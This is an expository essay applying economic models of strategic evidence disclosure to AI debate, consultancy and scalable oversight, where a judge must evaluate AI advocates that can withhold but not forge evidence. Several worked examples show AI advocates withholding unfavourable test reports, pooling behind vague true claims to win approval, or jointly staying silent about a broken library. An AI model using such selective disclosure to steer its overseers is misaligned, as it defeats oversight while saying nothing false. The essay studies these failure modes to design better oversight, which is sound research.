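# Strategic disclosure of evidence and the judging of AI advocates

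## The judge, the advocates and the evidence

In strategic disclosure, a party with a stake in the verdict chooses which evidence to show. Game theorists began to model it around 1980, using examples such as a seller who knows a product's faults, a company reporting to its investors, and opposing counsel in court. In each case, someone has to decide a matter that only interested parties fully understand. The theory concerns how much that person, the judge, can learn from advocates who may withhold evidence but cannot forge it.

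Developers of AI systems face a version of the same problem, which researchers call scalable oversight. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes it as the question of whether an overseer with limited resources can evaluate and steer a more capable system, even when the overseer cannot reproduce the system's reasoning. If such a system supports a conclusion with quotations or test results that the overseer can authenticate, the overseer is in much the same position as the economists' judge and has the same reason to wonder what evidence it has not seen.

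### AI debate and consultancy

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a method in which two AI systems each answer the same question and then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and each system is trained to win as often as it can. Suppose two systems, Alice and Bob, are asked where a traveller should go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. A traveller who had heard only "Alaska" could not have known whether there was a better answer. The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in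 some settings and fail in others.

Their theoretical case for debate concerns judges who can check very little. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers lie below 2 to the power 100. The judge can test a single number for primality but cannot test them all, so Alice must also state the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of the two half counts is false, and Bob points to it. Alice splits that half again, and after about a hundred rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests. More generally, if the debaters play perfectly and the judge is an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, debate can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who checks one system's answer, with no opponent to challenge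 it, can settle only questions in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify once somebody has found them.

Some questions also depend on material too large to show the judge, such as an enormous image or the whole internet, so the debaters may reveal small parts of it. Irving and colleagues write, "Debate only works if this revealed context cannot be a lie." In disclosure theory, the revealed parts are verifiable evidence. In the original proposal, the debaters choose their own answers and may even agree. But experimenters usually assign them opposite answers, which makes debate more like a trial and the economic models.

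Debate is usually compared with consultancy, which Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. In their version, a human judge chooses between two answers to a question about a science fiction story the judge has not read. A single expert who has read the story argues for one of the answers, chosen at random. The judge may ask questions and ends the session when ready. The expert may quote the story within a length limit, and the software marks each quotation as verbatim, so the judge can trust that the quotations are accurate, but the expert may have chosen them selectively. Michael and colleagues designed this as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method in which human ratings of a model's outputs serve as its reward. If the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, the method teaches the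 model only to sound truthful.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) acknowledges that consultancy is a rather easy baseline to beat, because the consultant has an even chance of being assigned the wrong answer. The study also tests open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend. Consultancy is nonetheless familiar, since a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in one, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out.

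### The disclosure game

A disclosure game models these situations by specifying only who knows what, who moves when and what each party wants. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) uses the following version.

1. Chance settles the truth, which is one of two states. Nobody observes it directly, and everybody starts from the same prior probability.
2. Each advocate either receives a piece of evidence about the state or receives nothing. The judge does not observe which.
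3. The advocates simultaneously show their evidence or stay silent. They cannot alter it, and an advocate who has nothing cannot prove that it has nothing.
4. The judge forms a belief about the state. Each advocate's payoff rises or falls in proportion to that belief, whatever the truth is, minus any cost of showing evidence or of withholding it.

In this example, a software patch is either safe or unsafe, with a prior probability of 1/2 for each. An advocate may hold a test report. The report's value, s, is the probability that the patch is safe given the report's contents. Before anyone sees the report, s is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. One advocate, perhaps the system that wrote the patch, tries to make the judge as confident as possible that the patch is safe. A second advocate, if there is one, tries to make that confidence as low as possible. If the judge ends up 70 percent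 confident that the patch is safe, their payoffs are 0.7 and −0.7 respectively, before any costs.

Bayes' rule revises a probability in light of evidence by multiplying each possibility's prior probability by how strongly that possibility predicts the evidence, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. In the example, the density of reports at a value s (how thickly they cluster around it) is 2s for safe patches and 2(1 − s) for unsafe ones. A report of 0.8 therefore has density 1.6 among safe patches and 0.4 among unsafe ones. With even priors, the odds that the patch is safe are four to one, so the judge's belief that it is safe is 0.8. The same calculation gives s for every report s, so a judge who sees the report ends up with the same belief as the advocate.

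Silence is harder to interpret, and doing so requires the concept of an equilibrium, a set of strategies and beliefs such that nobody gains by changing strategy alone and beliefs follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies. Suppose the advocate for the patch certainly holds a report, the judge knows this, and showing the report is free. Suppose also that the judge's nondisclosure belief, its probability that the patch is safe after seeing no report, is 0.5, the same as the prior. The advocate's best reply is to show reports above 0.5 and withhold those below. But then silence comes only from reports between 0 and 0.5, which average 0.25, so a belief of 0.5 after silence violates Bayes' rule. If the judge corrects its belief to 0.25, an advocate holding a report of 0.4 would rather show it than stay silent. The proposed combination is therefore not an equilibrium, and economists call the chain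 of further corrections it sets off unraveling.

In this calculation the judge is a player, and how it interprets an advocate's silence has to match what advocates actually do. Formal work on AI debate has often treated the judge differently. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), the two debaters play a zero-sum game, and the judge is a fixed parameter that shapes the rules and the payoffs. Such a model can show which arguments win before a given judge, but it leaves out how a judge should adjust once it knows that the debaters are selecting what it sees.

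### Cheap talk and Bayesian persuasion

Two related theories change what the informed party can do. In one, cheap talk, statements don't directly affect anyone's payoff and nobody can check them. *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2024) uses M(s) for the set of messages available to a sender who has learned that the probability is s. In the patch example, M(s) contains only the report s and silence. In cheap talk, M(s) is the same for every s, so an advocate whose report reads 0.1 can announce 0.9.

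Cheap talk from an advocate who wants one verdict regardless of the truth then gives the judge no information. If one announcement left the judge more confident in the patch than another, every advocate for the patch would make it. All the announcements that advocates make must therefore lead to the same belief, and since a Bayesian judge's beliefs average out to the prior, that belief is 0.5. Game theorists call this outcome babbling. Wolitzky (2024), in *Cheap Talk*, notes that it is always an equilibrium, even in games where talk could convey information.

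Talk conveys some information when the sender's and receiver's interests partly overlap. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that the sender then reveals only which of several intervals the truth lies in. In the textbook case that Wolitzky works through, the truth is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the receiver wants an accurate estimate, and the sender wants the estimate to be too high by a fixed amount. If that amount is 0.1, the most the receiver can learn is whether the truth lies above or below 0.3. A smaller amount allows narrower intervals. An advocate in a disclosure game has no such overlap of interests with the judge, so the judge can learn only from the evidence.

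*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) emphasises that there is a continuum between lying without penalty and being unable to lie, because in practice people can often misreport but face some penalty for it. Verifiable evidence is the limit at which the penalty becomes prohibitive.

In Bayesian persuasion the sender still cannot falsify evidence, but must decide what test to run before anybody knows the result, and cannot hide the result afterwards. The standard example, from Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), is a prosecutor who wants convictions. The judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Out of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, so the judge acquits everybody if there is no investigation and convicts 30 if the investigation is perfect. The prosecutor does better with a test that flags all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the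 70 innocent ones. Half of those flagged are guilty, so the judge convicts all 60, even knowing how the prosecutor designed the test.

The prosecutor can gain by choosing the test only if the verdict flips at a threshold. If the prosecutor's payoff were proportional to the judge's belief, as in the patch example, no choice of test would help, because the belief would average 0.3 under any of them. The prosecutor must also commit to the test before seeing its result. An advocate in a disclosure game, by contrast, already knows what its evidence shows when it decides whether to reveal it, and it has made no binding promise about what to reveal.

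*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2019) places all three theories in one model. The sender announces a plan for what it will reveal, learns the truth, and may then revise the plan in private, but with some fixed probability the original plan determines the message anyway. If that probability is zero, the model is cheap talk when messages are unverifiable and a disclosure game when they are verifiable. If it is one and messages are unverifiable, the model is Bayesian persuasion. Raising the probability makes unverifiable messages more informative, because the receiver has more reason to believe them, but it makes verifiable messages less informative, because a sender who can stick to a plan of withholding is under less pressure to reveal. So whether requiring AI advocates to follow a disclosure policy fixed in advance would help the judge would depend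 partly on who wrote the policy.

### Three ways for a judge to be weak

The same protocol can work for one judge and fail for another. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate helped human judges but gave weaker AI judges no comparable benefit in most settings. Experimenters often treat a judge's weakness as a single quantity, but this result is a reason to ask what a particular judge lacks.

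The basic disclosure game is about a judge who reasons without error but lacks facts because they have not seen the report. Anything that gets the missing material disclosed helps this judge, but greater ability does not make up for its absence. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), three AI judges of differing capability looked for errors in the same answers, once with the source document and once without. The more capable judges did not close the gap between the two conditions. When the answers contained no errors, judges without the document flagged 73 to 80 percent of the text as wrong, compared with 25 to 57 percent for judges who had it.

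A judge may instead see all the evidence but be able to check only a little of it. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, study a listener who must grant or refuse a request whose merit depends on two facts, and who can verify at most one of them. The patch judge would be in this position if the report summarised ten thousand test runs and the judge had time to open only one log. More disclosure does little for such a judge and may overwhelm it. The prime-counting debate is the right kind of remedy because it directs the judge's single check to the point that settles the dispute. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) makes the same distinction between experiments. Its judges see both the problem and the proposed answer and have to verify what they see, whereas the readers in Michael and colleagues' study had to reconstruct a hidden text from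 fragments.

A face-value judge updates on the evidence it is shown and infers nothing from what is missing. When the advocate shows only reports above 0.5, this judge's belief averages 0.75 when a report appears and stays at 0.5 when none does. Each happens half the time, so its average confidence in the patch is 0.625, although only half of all patches are safe and no individual report was misleading. In laboratory experiments, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) found in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* that many receivers were not skeptical enough about undisclosed information when they did not get repeated feedback. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) models judges who ignore selection altogether, but notes that most of the evidence points to too little skepticism rather than none.

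The first AI debate experiment used a face-value judge. Irving and colleagues trained an image classifier to recognise handwritten digits from six bright pixels picked at random, then let an honest debater and a liar choose the six pixels between them. The classifier still read the pixels as though they had been picked at random. The honest debater won 88.9 percent of the games, though this is not directly comparable with the classifier's 59.4 percent accuracy on random pixels, because in the debates it chose between two digits instead of ten. The successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this was because debaters could reveal only bright pixels, so an honest debater could not show the dark spot that would have ruled out an 8. Disclosure theorists call this partial provability, meaning that people cannot prove some of the true claims they know, and a more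 skeptical judge would not have solved the problem.

Whether a second advocate helps also depends on the judge's sophistication and knowledge. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that competition between advocates may be unnecessary when the judge reasons strategically and knows the relevant variables and the advocates' interests. When the judge lacks that sophistication or knowledge, competition is not generally enough to bring out the truth, although the judge may need less of both if the advocates' interests are sufficiently opposed.

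## Why a skeptical judge can force full disclosure

A judge who reasons about why evidence is missing may not need a second advocate or the power to compel disclosure. The argument goes back to Grossman and Hart's *Disclosure Laws and Take-Over Bids* (1980), Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981). In Milgrom's version, a salesman has several pieces of data about a product and earns a larger commission the more units a buyer chooses to buy. He can conceal any of the data but cannot misreport them, perhaps because the buyer can ask for a demonstration or because the law forbids false advertising. If reporting costs nothing and the buyer can tell when something is missing, the buyer adopts what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism" and assumes that any withheld information is very unfavourable,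 so the salesman does best to disclose everything.

### The argument step by step

When the advocate for the software patch is known to hold a report and can show it for free, a judge who starts by estimating a hidden report at 1/2 must lower that estimate to 1/4, because advocates with reports above 1/2 would show them. Advocates with reports between 1/4 and 1/2 then gain by showing theirs, and the reports that remain hidden average 1/8. Each correction halves the estimate, so it is below 1/2000 after ten corrections and keeps falling toward zero.

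Because this sequence starts from one particular guess, we still need to prove that every equilibrium ends in the same place. Let b be the judge's belief after silence in any equilibrium, and suppose that b is greater than zero. An advocate gets more by showing a report above b and by hiding one below it, so the hidden reports run from 0 to b and average b/2. Bayes' rule requires the judge's belief to equal that average, so b = b/2, which no positive number satisfies.

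That leaves b = 0. Every advocate with a report above zero then shows it, while an advocate with a report of exactly zero gets nothing whether it shows the report or stays silent. Silence has probability zero, so Bayes' rule does not restrict how the judge reads it, and reading it as a report of zero is consistent with the rest of the equilibrium. Full disclosure is therefore the only equilibrium outcome.

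The argument does not depend on the uniform distribution, which only simplified the arithmetic. In any group of hidden reports that are not all equally bad, some are better than the group's average, and the advocates holding them would rather show them. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, separate two claims that this reasoning combines. The weaker claim is that full disclosure is an equilibrium, which holds because an advocate gains nothing by leaving a gap when the judge assumes the worst about it. The stronger claim is that no other equilibrium exists, which requires every possible pool of advocates to contain at least one who strictly prefers to leave it. Most problems with unraveling arise when the weaker claim holds but the stronger one fails.

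The same reasoning applies to vague statements. Milgrom lets the salesman make any true statement, however imprecise, so the patch advocate could prove that its report lies between 0.3 and 0.9 without giving the figure. A skeptical judge would read this statement as 0.3. An advocate with a report of 0.7 would then prefer to give the exact number, and only an advocate whose report was 0.3 would be content with the range.

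Full disclosure doesn't hurt the advocate on average. In the patch example, a Bayesian judge's beliefs average 1/2 whether advocates show all their reports or none. Being able to prove what a report contains helps advocates with reports above 1/2 and hurts the others by the same total amount. But an advocate facing a skeptical judge loses the advantage it would have with a face-value judge, whose average confidence in the patch rose to 0.625.

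### What the argument assumes

The proof used six premises, some of them without saying so.

1. The judge knows that the advocate holds evidence. If the judge is unsure, an advocate with a weak report can pass for one that has nothing to show.
2. The advocate can prove exactly what it holds. If it cannot, an advocate with a strong report may have no way to distinguish itself from one with a weaker report.
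3. Showing evidence is free. If it is not, an advocate whose report is only slightly better than the judge's reading of silence keeps the report back and saves the cost.
4. The judge knows which way the advocate is biased.
5. The judge reasons about silence.
6. The judge's response moves with every change in belief, so the advocate gains from any increase in confidence, however small.

A judge can assume the worst about an advocate's silence only if it knows which way the advocate is biased. Suppose the judge hears from one advocate, who is equally likely to favour or oppose the patch, and cannot tell which. If the judge reads silence as 1/2, supporters hide reports below 1/2 and opponents hide reports above 1/2. The supporters' hidden reports average 1/4 and the opponents' average 3/4, so silence averages 1/2 overall, just as the judge assumed. This is the only equilibrium, and half of all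 reports stay hidden in it. If the judge were told whom the advocate works for, the advocate would disclose every report.

Some informed parties do not want others to think they are strong. Ali and colleagues study parties who never strictly gain from proving everything they know. In one of their cases, a monopolist sells a good to a buyer whose value for it is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. A buyer who proves a value of 0.8 faces a price of 0.8 and keeps no surplus. If buyers prove nothing, the monopolist's best price is 0.5, and the same buyer keeps a surplus of 0.3. No buyer has a reason to prove anything, so silence is stable.

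Partial disclosure can also be stable, and better for buyers. If buyers with values below 0.5 prove only that their values are below 0.5, the monopolist charges them 0.25 and still charges everyone else 0.5. Ali and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, equilibria of the disclosure game can come arbitrarily close to the average payoffs that buyers and the monopolist would get under any way of informing the monopolist, from telling it nothing to telling it everything. The advocates in the patch example differ from these buyers because a supporter of the patch always prefers a more confident judge.

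The premise about reasoning does not have to hold as strictly, at least in the patch example, because a judge who takes only a few steps still gets most of the benefit. If the judge reads silence as b and the advocate responds by hiding everything below b, the judge's average confidence exceeds the truth by b²/2. This excess is 0.125 for a judge who treats silence as uninformative (b = 1/2) and about 0.031 for one who makes a single correction and stops at b = 1/4. Each further correction divides it by four.

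### Judges who only approve or reject

Many judges only choose an action, such as whether to deploy the patch, and don't report a degree of confidence. An advocate that has already won approval then gains nothing from making the judge more confident. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova and Zhang, 2025) shows how this undermines unraveling whenever the judge chooses among a finite number of actions.

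Suppose the judge approves the patch if its probability of being safe is at least 0.6, and the advocate cares only about approval. The advocate can also prove that s is at least 0.2 without revealing s, for example with a certificate that the patch passed some minimum standard. If every advocate with a report of 0.2 or more presents only this claim, their reports range from 0.2 to 1 and average 0.6, which is just enough for the judge to approve.

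Nobody can do better by changing strategy. Advocates with reports above 0.2 already get the verdict they want, even one with a report of 0.95, which would have shown its report in the original game. Advocates with reports below 0.2 cannot prove the claim because it is false for them. If they present some other vague but true claim, a skeptical judge assumes the lowest report consistent with it and rejects the patch. The judge approves the patch 80 percent of the time. Had it seen every report, it would have approved only the 40 percent of patches with reports of at least 0.6.

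This result depends on the vague claim. If the advocate could only show the whole report or stay silent, an advocate could never win by staying silent. If silence did win, every advocate with a report below 0.6 would stay silent, so the hidden reports would average at most 1/2 and the judge would reject. But if approval needed a belief of only 0.5, all advocates could stay silent and win, because the judge's prior would already be high enough.

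Claims with other cutoffs can also occur in equilibrium. To see how much the judge loses under them, suppose the judge gains 4 points for approving a safe patch, loses 6 for approving an unsafe one and gets nothing for rejecting. The judge should then approve a patch only if the probability that it is safe is at least 0.6. For every 100 patches, the equilibria compare as follows.

| Claim that wins approval | Patches approved | Safe among them | Unsafe among them | Judge's points |
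|---|---|---|---|---|
| "s is at least 0.6" | 40 | 32 | 8 | 80 |
| "s is at least 0.4" | 60 | 42 | 18 | 60 |
| "s is at least 0.2" | 80 | 48 | 32 | 0 |

With the 0.6 cutoff, the judge reaches the same verdicts as under full disclosure. With the 0.2 cutoff, the judge is no better off than if it had rejected every patch without hearing the advocate, even though everything the advocate said was true and the judge interpreted every claim correctly.

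Titova and Zhang characterise all the equilibria in which each report always leads to the same verdict. Such an outcome can arise if and only if two conditions hold. First, the advocate must do at least as well with each report as it would by revealing that report completely, since it always has that option. Second, each verdict must be the judge's best choice given the average of the reports that lead to it. In the patch example, every report above 0.6 must therefore win, the winning reports must average at least 0.6, and the losing ones must average no more than 0.6.

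The proof constructs the equilibrium directly. The advocate states which group its report belongs to, and the judge gives the verdict intended for that group. If the advocate says anything else, the judge adopts the interpretation that is worst for the advocate among those the evidence allows. The advocate cannot name the wrong group because its claims must be true.

These equilibrium conditions permit outcomes that are hard to imagine with a real judge. For example, the advocate could win with the claim "s is either at most 0.15 or at least 0.6", because the reports that fit it average slightly more than 0.6. The judge would then approve some of the worst patches while rejecting all those in between.

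When the verdict is yes or no, the advocate can also do as well as it could under Bayesian persuasion, where it commits in advance to what the judge will learn about the report. Here it wins 80 percent of the time, and it could not win more often even if it could commit. Titova and Zhang prove that, in general, the advocate can do as well without commitment as with it when the judge has two actions and the evidence varies continuously.

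This does not hold for Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, whose defendants are either guilty or innocent. The prosecutor's best test convicts three in every seven innocent defendants. But a prosecutor who already knew that a defendant was innocent would send a message that was sure to convict, if one was available, so the plan fails. With verifiable evidence and no commitment, the prosecutor convicts only the 30 guilty defendants out of 100, instead of 60 defendants. Finely graded evidence solves this problem because the advocate can put some weak cases in the winning group and leave others out without randomising.

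Pooling is harder when there are more than two possible verdicts, but it can still happen. In *Withholding Verifiable Information*, Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026) consider a seller whose product's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The buyer wants the product bundled with an add-on if its expected quality is at least 3/4, the product alone if it is between 1/2 and 3/4, and nothing otherwise. If the seller earns 1 from the bundle and nothing from the product alone, the choice is in effect yes or no again, and all qualities from 1/2 to 1 can pool at an average of exactly 3/4.

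If the product alone earns 0.5, the seller's best equilibrium is more complicated. Products of quality between 5/16 and 11/16 sell alone. Products above 11/16 sell in the bundle, as do those between 1/4 and 5/16, which bring the bundle's average quality down to 3/4. If the product alone earns 0.6, the plan that a seller able to commit would choose no longer works, because it requires selling some products of quality above 3/4 without the add-on. Their sellers would instead prove the quality and sell the bundle.

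With uniformly distributed reports, an advocate's pool for the top verdict can extend as far below that verdict's threshold as the top of the scale is above it. The pool reaches down to 0.2 for a threshold of 0.6, but only to 0.8 for a threshold of 0.9. A judge who awarded one of ten evenly spaced grades would therefore recover much of the information that a yes-or-no judge loses, if the advocate cares about every grade. The extra grades make no difference if a manager deploys every patch that scores above 0.6, because the advocate then cares only about passing that threshold.

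Full disclosure is also an equilibrium in all these cases. Shishkin and colleagues find that the same setting can support full disclosure, the sender's favourite equilibrium, and equilibria with every sender payoff in between. The theory therefore does not predict which equilibrium will occur, and how the judge usually interprets vague claims can decide it. Suppose the judge treats "s is at least 0.2" as if the report read exactly 0.2, and rejects. Advocates with reports above 0.6 then have to show them to win. Only advocates who would lose anyway still make the vague claim, so the judge's skepticism is justified.

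The judge can keep to this policy most easily in the equilibrium that is worst for it. When the winning claim is "s is at least 0.2", the judge earns zero points whether it accepts or refuses, so it loses nothing by refusing. But if advocates are already relying on the claim "s is at least 0.4", refusing it loses the judge 60 points per 100 patches until they adapt, and a judge that has not committed in advance to refusing may accept it.

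A judge who takes evidence at face value would do far worse with vague evidence than with silence. An advocate whose report reads 0.1 could prove that it reads either 0.1 or something above 0.6, and the judge would then be about 80 percent confident in the patch.

### How people read silence

Jin and colleagues ran a laboratory version of the disclosure game to test whether people draw the inferences that unraveling needs. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and how much each sender withheld was closely related to what that sender expected receivers to do. Those expectations were accurate on average. Senders therefore withheld evidence because they expected receivers to be lenient, not because they misunderstood the game.

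*Disclosure of information under competition* (Sheth, 2019) builds on this design, with the same payoffs and a treatment much like its no-feedback treatment. A sender sees a number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and either reveals it truthfully or leaves the receiver with a blank. The receiver then guesses the number, in steps of one half. The receiver earns 110 points for an exact guess, 90 if off by one, and about 57 if off by two. The sender earns more for higher guesses, whatever the number is. Thirty-four senders each played 30 rounds against changing receivers.

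In equilibrium, senders reveal every number except possibly 1, and receivers guess 1 when they see a blank. In Sheth's study, senders came close to this only when their numbers were high.

| Sender's number | Times drawn | Revealed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 7% |
| 2 | 240 | 25% |
| 3 | 192 | 71% |
| 4 | 168 | 91% |
| 5 | 240 | 97% |

In theory, senders should stay silent only when they draw a 1, which happened in 18 percent of rounds. They stayed silent in 426 of 1,020 rounds, about 42 percent. The numbers they hid averaged 1.85, well below the overall average of about 3, so unraveling had clearly begun, but it stopped partway.

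Given these frequencies, guessing 2 after every blank would have earned a receiver the most, about 96 points on average. Guessing 1, the equilibrium response, would have earned about 89, and guessing 3, as if silence carried no information, about 79. Extreme skepticism is therefore a mistake against senders who sometimes withhold good numbers, though in this game it would have lost fewer points than naivety.

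A few such lapses also protect weak senders. Only 77 of the 426 hidden numbers were 3 or higher. Without them, the best guess after a blank would have fallen to 1.5, and a sender with a 2 would have had a reason to reveal it.

Every five rounds, Sheth paid participants to estimate how the other side was behaving, and the estimates help explain the receivers' error. Receivers were about right on how often senders revealed low numbers, but they underestimated how often senders revealed intermediate and high ones. They therefore overestimated how many of the withheld numbers were good. Jin and colleagues likewise found that receivers' guesses were strongly related to their stated beliefs, and that many receivers were too generous in both. A receiver can therefore understand that withheld numbers tend to be low and still overestimate them.

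Sheth also ran a version in which receivers saw two senders, each with a separate number, and chose the one they preferred, who was then more likely to be paid. Senders in this version revealed 41 percent of their 2s and 85 percent of their 3s. Receivers' guesses about blanks did not change significantly, but they earned more because they had fewer blanks to interpret.

Receivers lack skepticism without repeated feedback, but they can sometimes learn it from experience. In a 1989 auction experiment by Forsythe and colleagues, which Sheth summarises, buyers came to assume the worst as the sessions went on, and the full-disclosure equilibrium emerged through unraveling, as the theory describes. In a later auction experiment by Penczynski and Zhang, however, buyers did not adjust their bids for sellers' selective disclosure.

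One of the closest tests outside the laboratory comes from the film industry. Studios normally show a film to critics before its release, but sometimes they refuse, which is called a cold opening. In *To Review or Not to Review?*, Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012) asked whether audiences understand what a cold opening implies about a film's quality. The theory's other premises hold reasonably well. In an earlier draft of the paper, which used a smaller sample, the median production budget was $35 million, while screenings for critics cost only thousands of dollars. Studios also know roughly how good their films are because they almost always show them to test audiences. If audiences reasoned as the theory requires, studios should withhold only the very worst films from critics and gain nothing by doing so.

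The same three researchers extended the analysis in *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field* (2013), which covers 1,414 films widely released in the United States from 2000 to 2009. Studios withheld 163 of them from critics. These were mostly bad films. Their average critics' rating was 30 out of 100, and none scored as high as 67. After adjusting for quality, budget, advertising, genre and other characteristics, Brown and colleagues found that withheld films took in about 23 percent more on their opening weekend than reviewed films. The estimates rose to between 35 and 55 percent when they compared withheld films only with reviewed films that had been similarly likely to be withheld.

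Two further patterns suggest that audiences overestimated these films. IMDb users rated withheld films about half a point lower, on a ten-point scale, than reviewed films of comparable quality, as disappointed viewers would. The extra revenue was also smaller in Mexico, where films typically opened later and American reviews were already available.

The estimates do not establish cause and effect, as Brown and colleagues acknowledge. Studios choose which films to withhold and never withhold excellent ones, so some unmeasured quality of the chosen films might explain part of the difference. One candidate is an unusually good trailer for a terrible film, but withheld films with unusually large marketing budgets did worse, which counts against that explanation. Many moviegoers may also not notice that reviews are missing. That would be a failure of attention more than of reasoning, although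 an advocate benefits from either.

Brown and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which people take different numbers of steps through the unraveling argument. On a quality scale from 0 to 100, a moviegoer who takes no steps expects an unreviewed film to be average, at 50. A moviegoer who takes one step expects 25. The early draft of *To Review or Not to Review?* estimated that moviegoers took 1.12 steps on average, while studios acted as if audiences took about eight. If those figures are right, studios initially disclosed far more than they needed to because they overestimated how far their audiences would follow the argument.

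The studios seem to have learned this. They withheld about 6 percent of films from critics between 2000 and 2005 and about 18 percent between 2006 and 2009. The opening-weekend advantage of withheld films was about 6 percent in the earlier period, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, though the estimate included only 43 withheld films. It was about 35 percent in the later period. Brown and colleagues suggest that studios learned from seeing unreviewed films do well, while moviegoers learned more slowly.

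## Two opposed advocates who know the same facts

People are often too trusting when an advocate stays silent, so a judge may need a second advocate to bring out information that skepticism alone does not. Milgrom and Roberts identified when a second advocate is enough. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) summarize the result by saying that full revelation is the only equilibrium if, in each state, some sender wants that state to be known.

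### Why a face-value judge can be enough

Suppose the supporter and the opponent of the software patch hold the same report. The judge takes evidence at face value and stays at a belief of 0.5 unless one of them shows the report. The supporter shows it if it would raise the judge's belief, and the opponent shows it if it would lower it. The judge therefore always reaches the correct belief without considering what silence means.

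The general proof is by contradiction. A conclusion is mistaken if it differs from the one that the full evidence supports. Suppose that some equilibrium leads the judge to a mistaken conclusion. By assumption, one of the advocates would prefer the judge to reach the correct one. That advocate can show all the evidence. Its rival can add only true statements, which cannot contradict that evidence, so the judge reaches the correct conclusion. The advocate gains by this change of strategy, so the supposed equilibrium is not an equilibrium.

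The proof holds however the judge interprets a gap in the evidence, but it assumes that either advocate could disclose all the evidence alone, that the judge would understand it once disclosed, and that at least one advocate would want to correct any mistake the judge could make. The last condition holds in the patch example because a belief above the report's value hurts the opponent and a belief below it hurts the supporter.

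Neither advocate has to give a balanced account. Suppose that, instead of one report, there are four independent test results. One is four times as likely to come from a safe patch as from an unsafe one, and another is twice as likely. The other two are twice and eight times as likely to come from an unsafe patch as from a safe one. Starting from even odds, a face-value judge who heard only the supporter would see the two favourable results and be 89 percent confident that the patch is safe. One who heard only the opponent would see the two unfavourable results and be 6 percent confident. With both advocates present, the judge sees all four results and reaches the correct figure of 33 percent.

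This judge also needs less background knowledge than the skeptical judge who faces a single advocate. The skeptical judge has to know that four results exist to be suspicious when one is missing, while a judge who hears opposed advocates can be unaware of a result until one of them produces it.

A second advocate also stops vague claims from helping the supporter when the judge can only approve or reject. With only the supporter, the claim "s is at least 0.2" won approval for 80 patches in 100 and left the judge with zero points. An opponent with the same report would show it whenever s was between 0.2 and 0.6. The judge would then approve only the 40 patches that deserve it and earn 80 points. The judge might still not learn the exact report, because advocates who care only about the verdict have no reason to correct errors that don't affect the verdict.

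### When both advocates prefer the same mistake

Rivals are not always opposed in the way the proof requires. Suppose two AI systems each propose a patch, and both patches depend on the same software library. Each system earns 1 point if the judge installs its patch and nothing otherwise. The judge thinks the library is probably sound, in which case either patch would work, and plans to toss a coin. Both systems know that the library is broken, so neither patch will work. If they say nothing, each expects half a point. If either reveals the fault, the judge installs neither patch and both get nothing. Both therefore stay silent, and a face-value judge installs a broken patch even though the systems are competing and have said nothing false.

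A skeptical judge would do better here. If the systems can prove that a sound library is sound, the judge can treat a lack of proof as a sign that the library is broken. Milgrom and Roberts find that in some settings competition and skepticism are sufficient only together.

Both systems might stay silent about the fault even if the payoffs were zero-sum. Suppose each system also received half a point when the judge installed neither patch. Neither would then lose by revealing the fault, but neither would gain. The proof requires an advocate who strictly prefers the truth, such as a third system that earns a point for showing that neither patch works.

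Milgrom and Roberts also mention judges who try to serve the interested parties. For example, if the judge wants to choose whatever gives the parties the highest total payoff, any mistake lowers that total, so at least one party loses from it and has a reason to correct it.

### Claims that stand unless somebody refutes them

So far, any advocate could prove the whole truth. Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, study what happens when nobody can. Lipman (2002), in *Language and Economics*, gives an example based on a slightly modified version of their model. A judge has to set the damages that one party owes another, and the true amount is one of 1,000 possible figures. The claimant wants a high figure and has no evidence. The defendant wants a low one and can rule out any false figure, but only one per message.

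A judge with time for two messages does much better to hear one from each side than to take both from the defendant, even though the defendant has all the evidence. The judge asks the claimant to name a figure, then gives the defendant one chance to refute it. The judge accepts the figure unless the defendant refutes it, in which case the judge draws the conclusion that is worst for the claimant. The claimant's best strategy is therefore to name the true figure, which nobody can refute. Two messages from the defendant would rule out only two figures, and in any equilibrium there is some pair of messages from which the judge learns nothing more, leaving at least 998 possibilities.

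The judge would learn less even from 500 messages sent by the defendant alone. The claimant's statement is cheap talk, which conveys nothing when an advocate with a fixed aim speaks unopposed. It is informative here because the defendant can disprove it if it is false.

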